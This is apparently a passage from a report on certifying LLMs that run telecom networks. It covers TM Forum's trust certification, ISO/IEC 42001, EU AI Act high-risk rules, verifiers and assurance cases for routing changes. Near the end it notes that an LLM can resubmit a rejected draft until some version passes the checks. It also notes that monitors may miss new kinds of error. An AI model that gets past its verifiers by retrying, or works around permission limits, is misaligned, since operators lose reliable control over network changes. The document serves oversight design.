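| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Behaviour | Risk analysis, test results, logs and documentation | Yes, against the provider's own pass marks |

### TM Forum's certificate and the missing evidence

TM Forum announced its governance certification in October 2026 with the consultancy Accenture and ten founding operators. According to TelecomTV, operators will have to show how they apply controls in four areas (policy, people, process and platforms) and how well those controls work. A written policy therefore won't be enough, and an operator might have to show, for example, that its drift alarm goes off when someone feeds it altered data.

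TelecomTV's *What’s up with… TM Forum, Etisalat, telco capex* adds that the scheme will measure maturity, workforce readiness and accountability, and will assign trust levels. Neither article mentions a test of a model's outputs or a maximum error rate. Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* says a multi-year deal "will result in" the certification, so an operator should ask which parts are already available. It should also ask who carries out the assessments, because the scheme's supporters include AWS and ServiceNow, which sell AI products to operators.

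TM Forum had found a reason for such a scheme in its June 2026 survey with IBM, in which 72% of respondents trusted their AI but only 14% could show evidence. TM Forum's chief analyst, Mark Newman, explains in *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success* that the survey covered 130 operators and counted only evidence that an outsider could review. The 14% is about 18 companies, and if the 130 were a random sample of operators, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 8% to 20%.

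The survey measured whether evidence exists, not how often the AI is wrong, so its results don't show whether an operator's model is good. The survey also didn't support one of its starting hypotheses, that operators deploy AI faster than they can govern it. Deployment and governance advanced at roughly the same pace. Operators had written rules but weren't collecting evidence from their running systems that people and systems followed them.

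Newman argues that statements from a company's auditors won't work for autonomous systems, and that operators need continuous monitoring of the kind they already use to protect their revenue. This seems right for an LLM that makes hundreds of changes between audits.

### Certificates for processes and products

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assign responsibilities for AI, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its systems and correct problems. It doesn't set a maximum error rate. An outside auditor reads the records, interviews staff and checks that practice matches the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year, so an operator that updates its LLM weekly could use about 156 versions under one certificate. The standard allows this because the auditor certifies how the operator handles updates, not the individual versions.

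TM Forum is also preparing a certification for Model as a Service, its blueprint for running models from different suppliers under common controls. In July 2026, TM Forum and the operator Mauritius Telecom were still defining the criteria, which will cover updates, monitoring, security and costs (TM Forum, 2026). The term "performance assurance" appears in the plans, so the certification might include some testing of outputs.

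GSMA's Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme combines an audit of how a supplier develops its products with laboratory tests based on 3GPP's security specifications. A laboratory can check, for instance, that a base station refuses a login with the wrong credentials. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes related legal duties, including dealing with vulnerabilities after a product goes on sale. The European Commission has published guidance for manufacturers on how to comply (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). These requirements matter for an agent that attackers might try to hijack. But a secure router will still accept a wrong route from an LLM that has permission to send it, much as AT&T's network accepted a faulty piece of equipment from an authorised employee.

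### Schemes that test behaviour

TM Forum's autonomy-level validations have relied on documents. In March 2026, the organisation added tests on live networks for operators in China, through a partnership with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think-tank (TM Forum, 2026). Live tests are better evidence than documents, but they still measure how the network performs. A network can perform well because guards and engineers stopped most of what its LLM proposed. Guy Lupo of TM Forum told TelecomTV that an operator "can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted".

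The O-RAN ALLIANCE, which writes specifications for radio networks built from several suppliers' parts, certifies equipment that follows its interfaces and awards badges for products that work together. An operator that adds an AI application to such a network needs those interfaces to work. A pass shows that the application's messages arrive in the right form, but those messages may still specify the wrong antenna tilt.

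India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, has drawn up a standard for assessing and rating the robustness of AI in telecom networks. Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unusual or deliberately misleading. Of these schemes, it is the most similar to an operator's acceptance test with reworded incidents. Operators have to read a robustness rating alongside an accuracy score, because a model that blamed the power supply for every fault would be perfectly robust to rewording but often wrong.

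ETSI's approach addresses certificates that go out of date. In a continuous conformity assessment, the assessor turns each requirement into something software can measure, such as the share of drafts that a verifier rejects. Software collects these measurements while the system runs, and the assessment is repeated at set intervals or after a change. ETSI supplies the procedure, but somebody else has to supply the requirements and pass marks. As with drift monitoring, a new kind of mistake could go unnoticed while the rejection rate stays steady.

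### When the EU AI Act applies to a telecom network

The AI Act is legally binding and places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The Act takes its list of such infrastructure from an EU directive, which includes public telecom networks.

*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, sets out three conditions that must all hold for a system to be high-risk. The provider must intend the system to be a safety component, the use must concern one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and the authorities must have designated the company that uses the system as a "critical entity". The same software could therefore be high-risk at a national operator but not at a small one. The national operator doesn't have to tell its supplier about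 the designation and can instead demand compliance in its purchasing documents.

The main difficulty is interpreting the term "safety component". Article 3(14) of the Act covers a component that performs a safety function or one whose failure would endanger people or property. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that meeting either condition is enough. An LLM that could cut off calls to an ambulance service by making a bad routing change therefore looks like a safety component.

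The Commission reads "safety component" more narrowly for infrastructure. According to McCann FitzGerald, its draft guidelines require the system to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity against risks that would lead to injury or damage. Recital 55 of the Act adds that the infrastructure could function without a safety component. That is true of a data centre's fire alarm but not of routing, which a network needs to run.

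The European Commission lists a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as an example of a high-risk system. It says that systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise the network, predict its load or help engineers use a maintenance guide have no direct safety function. Those four uses cover most of what operators do with LLMs today, and Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian would probably count as network optimisation.

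None of the telecom examples concerns emergency calls, so an operator has to reason from other industries. The Commission treats a traffic-light control system as high-risk partly because a malfunction could delay ambulances. A bad forecast of imbalances on the electricity grid can affect the grid's stability, but the Commission doesn't treat the forecasting system as high-risk because it has no direct link to the harm. An LLM that drafts routing changes for a verifier and an engineer to check resembles the forecasting system. An LLM that decides alone whether to block a change that would cut off emergency calls is closer to the traffic-light system, but it doesn't protect anything physical, so a court could rule either way on whether it is high-risk.

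A system can be high-risk even if an engineer approves its outputs. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that this status depends on the system's intended purpose, whether or not a human is involved. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) adds that sales material counts as evidence of that purpose, along with instructions and technical documents. A supplier that promises in a brochure to "protect emergency calling" may therefore have changed its product's legal status.

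All of this could change, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. On 12 November 2026, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still referred to the guidelines as a draft.

### What high-risk status requires, and from when

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs and technical documentation, arrange human oversight, and register the system. An operator that builds its own system counts as its provider. Three articles of the Act bear directly on LLMs. Article 9 requires tests against measures and probability thresholds that the provider sets in advance. Article 14 requires oversight that takes account of automation bias. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider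 must state in the instructions.

For critical infrastructure, the Act lets providers assess their own systems without an outside body. A supplier's declaration that its network AI conforms to the Act would therefore be the developer's own statement, not a certification in the sense used here. A buyer who wants an independent opinion has to ask for one.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Readers may still see the old date, which TM Forum (2026) gave when it announced its survey in June. For safety components of regulated products, such as radio equipment, the duties apply from 2 August 2028 if the product needs an assessment by an outside body.

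Late standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a "harmonised" European standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. The published standard covers the provider's quality management, so, like ISO/IEC 42001, it doesn't help decide how accurate a routing LLM should be. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates don't depend on the standards.

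A system already in use before December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, although one that a public authority uses must comply by August 2030. This exemption is hard to apply to LLM systems because they change so often. Giving a drafting tool permission to execute its own changes is presumably a significant design change, while correcting a sentence in a prompt presumably isn't. Replacing the model with its successor falls between these cases, so an operator that relies on the exemption should record why it thinks the exemption will still apply before each replacement.

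### Specifications and varying outputs

An assessor who certifies behaviour needs a published definition of correct behaviour. The industry has not agreed on one for "a good routing change" or "a sound diagnosis". The most practical answer is to certify a list of narrow properties, such as "no change removes a site's last route to the emergency call centre", and to publish the list with the certificate. TM Forum says it is working on a common machine-readable policy language, which would at least let operators write such lists in the same form.

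A list of properties that suits the whole industry can't include local rules, such as the one about the hospital's backup line. If operators write their own lists instead, they may leave out, perhaps unintentionally, the properties their LLMs tend to break. Two certificates with the same title could then cover quite different properties.

Ordinary equipment tests also assume that a product will behave the same way each time. Because an LLM's output varies, an assessor can instead certify an error rate over repeated runs, but demonstrating a low rate takes tens of thousands of tests, and the result holds only for requests similar to those tested. Making the model always choose the most likely token doesn't remove the problem, because engineers word the same request in different ways.

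Attaching the requirement to each output is better where possible. The certificate would then state that no draft takes effect without a verifier's report that it has the listed properties. If the LLM writes a good draft on one run and a bad one on the next, the verifier blocks the bad one and the operator loses a few minutes. This approach doesn't work for written answers and most diagnoses, because no verifier can prove them correct. For those, an assessor can only use the error rate.

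### Closed models and silent updates

An operator that buys access to an LLM often can't find out what data its supplier used to train it, how the supplier tested it or what changed in the last version. Lupo told TelecomTV that operators should be able to show where a model came from and what data it was trained on before giving it more responsibility. Few operators could show this for a closed model.

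Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training content, and give companies that build on a model the information needed to understand its abilities and limits. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Operators can ask for more in their contracts. Terje Jensen, who is responsible for business security at the Norwegian operator Telenor, told TelecomTV that Telenor asks its suppliers whether they use frontier AI models to search for vulnerabilities and wants early notice of what they find. Operators could also ask for early notice of failed tests and known errors.

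But the law protects suppliers' trade secrets, and a general description of a model won't reveal how it handles one vendor's route maps. An independent laboratory could examine the model under a confidentiality agreement, with access to the internal activations required for the auditing method described earlier. The operator would then have to trust a verdict it can't check, based on tests run without its own prompt, documents and tools. An operator that can't accept this may have to choose a model whose weights it can hold, even if a closed one scores higher.

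An operator that has the weights can also prevent silent updates, because software can calculate a digital fingerprint of the file and refuse to run a model that doesn't match the certified one. With a hosted model, the operator has only a version name and the supplier's promise that nothing behind the name has changed. A contract can require a fixed version and, say, 90 days' notice of its withdrawal. Running fixed test cases every night can reveal some breaches, but would probably miss a small change that affects only rare requests. The supplier will eventually withdraw every version, so a fixed version only postpones the new assessment.

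### Agents from several vendors, and missing pass marks

If an operator combines ten agents from different suppliers, each with its own certificate, none of the certificates covers the combination. The two energy-saving agents described earlier, which put neighbouring cells to sleep at the same time, could each pass any test run on it alone.

In March 2026, TM Forum launched a project on secure interactions between agents that includes the common policy language (TM Forum, 2026). If every agent's actions go through software that enforces the same policy, the assessor can examine that software once and needs to know less about each agent. This works only as well as the policy does, because somebody has to think of combined cases like the two sleeping cells and write rules for them.

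The alternative is to test the whole collection together. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, though many of these never interact. If each supplier updates its agent monthly, the operator has a new combination about every three days, which is far too often for a full assessment. An operator can reduce the work by making one company responsible for the assembled system and by releasing all ten updates together once a quarter, but some agents would then run for weeks with faults their suppliers have already fixed.

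However well a system is tested, it needs a pass mark, and no organization has set one for LLMs in networks. The AI Act requires a threshold but lets the provider choose it. The most defensible method is to derive the threshold from the harm the operator can tolerate, as in the earlier calculations. The same LLM can then fairly pass at an operator that limits the reach of each error and fail at one that doesn't, so a supplier can't honestly advertise a single pass for every network.

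An operator that sets its own pass mark has a reason to set it low. A regulator could require the operator to publish the mark and the calculation behind it before testing starts, so that outsiders could dispute the assumptions. Little more is possible until regulators agree on how much harm is tolerable.

### An assurance case for routing changes

An assurance case gathers these separate pieces into one argument that an outsider can attack. Here is a sketch for an LLM that drafts changes to route maps. The claim must be narrow enough to test:

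*Until 31 March, this version of the LLM may draft route-map changes for the operator's 200 border routers. Fewer than one released change in 10,000 will cut off emergency calls or interrupt service for more than 1,000 customers.*

The argument doesn't assume that the LLM is usually right. A harmful draft causes the harm in the claim only if it gets past the verifier and then spreads before the canary release and rollback can contain it. Each supporting claim needs its own evidence, and certain events make that evidence void:

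| Supporting claim | Evidence | Events that void it |
|---|---|---|
| The written requirements cover the harms in the claim | Review by engineers; replays of past outages; deliberately broken configurations that the requirements reject | An outage that no requirement would have prevented; a new service |
| Every released change meets those requirements | A verifier's report for each change; regular comparison with emulated routers | An upgrade of the routers' software; an edit to the verifier; a "proved" property that turns out false |
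| Few of the LLM's harmful drafts get past the verifier | Tests of this version with the current prompt and documents; an audit of drafts that passed | A new model, prompt or document store; requests of an unfamiliar kind |
| A bad change stays small and brief | Canary results; rollback drills | A failed drill; a redesign that lets faults spread further |
| The LLM has no other way to change a router | Permission settings; attempts to get round them | A new tool or account; a change that the records can't explain |

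An upgrade of the routers' software on 3 March would void the second row but would not affect the LLM's test results. The proofs might no longer describe what the routers do, so the operator would have to compare the verifier with the new software before relying on its reports to release another draft. If the supplier replaced the model a week later, that change would void the third row instead. Without the table, an operator might rerun the LLM's tests after both events and not recheck the verifier.

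Software can enforce the expiry. Before each release, a guard compares the current versions of the model, prompt, document store, verifier and router software with those in the assurance case. If one doesn't match, the guard sends the draft to an engineer or blocks it. Some events, such as the discovery of a missing requirement, don't change a version number, so a named person needs the authority to suspend the case by hand.

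The greatest danger with an assurance case is that people write it to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An operator that has gone two years without an incident could make the same assumption. An assurance case with no recorded objections has probably not had a serious review, so the operator can pay an outside assessor to look for reasons why each row might be false, and record every objection with its answer.

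### Renewing a certificate without starting again

If an assessment takes six weeks and the supplier updates the model every month, the certificate will never cover the version in use. Voluntary schemes could copy an exception in Article 43 of the AI Act. A substantial modification of a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment, but if the system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

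An operator could agree on a similar plan with its assessor. The plan might allow a new version of the same model if it passes 5,000 fixed cases with no new critical failures, does as well as the old version on a hidden set, and runs for two weeks in shadow mode. A different supplier's model, a new kind of router or permission to execute changes would still require a full assessment.

This saves most of the work for routine updates, but it depends on the first plan anticipating how later versions might fail. A new version that passes all 5,000 cases may still write filters in a style that no case contains. It is sensible to limit updates under one plan, perhaps to four, and to have the assessor replace some of the cases at each update.

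### Is it enough to certify the surrounding system?

Some engineers would leave the LLM out of the certificate. They would treat its output as untrusted, and they think the operator needs to certify only the verifier, guards, canary release and rollback that protect the network from the LLM's errors. TM Forum (2026) describes a software architecture consistent with this view, in which AI agents work alongside conventional systems of record and control points enforce limits on the agents.

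This approach certifies the software around the model and leaves the model's reasoning uncertified, as a human engineer's is. The surrounding software is conventional, so assessors know how to test it, and parts of it are short enough to prove correct. The operator doesn't need the supplier's confidential information and can replace the model without losing the certificate.

The objection is that most of these checks catch only a share of errors, and that share depends on who or what makes the errors. Suppose the checks let through one harmful change in 100. If engineers submit ten harmful changes a month, one gets through roughly every ten months. If an LLM drafts ten times as many changes, with the same share of harmful ones, one gets through roughly every month, even though the checks work as well as they did when the assessor certified them. An LLM can also resubmit a rejected draft until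 some version passes, which few engineers have the patience to do, and its mistakes may be of a kind the checks have never been applied to.

The view is sound for a property that a verifier proves for every change, because the source of the draft then makes no difference, but not for canary releases, human review or any other check that can miss harmful drafts. A certificate for those checks has to state how many harmful drafts the assessor assumed, and of what kinds. The operator then has to test its LLM to confirm that it stays within those assumptions. For written answers and diagnoses, the surrounding system may be one engineer reading a screen, which leaves very little to certify besides the LLM.
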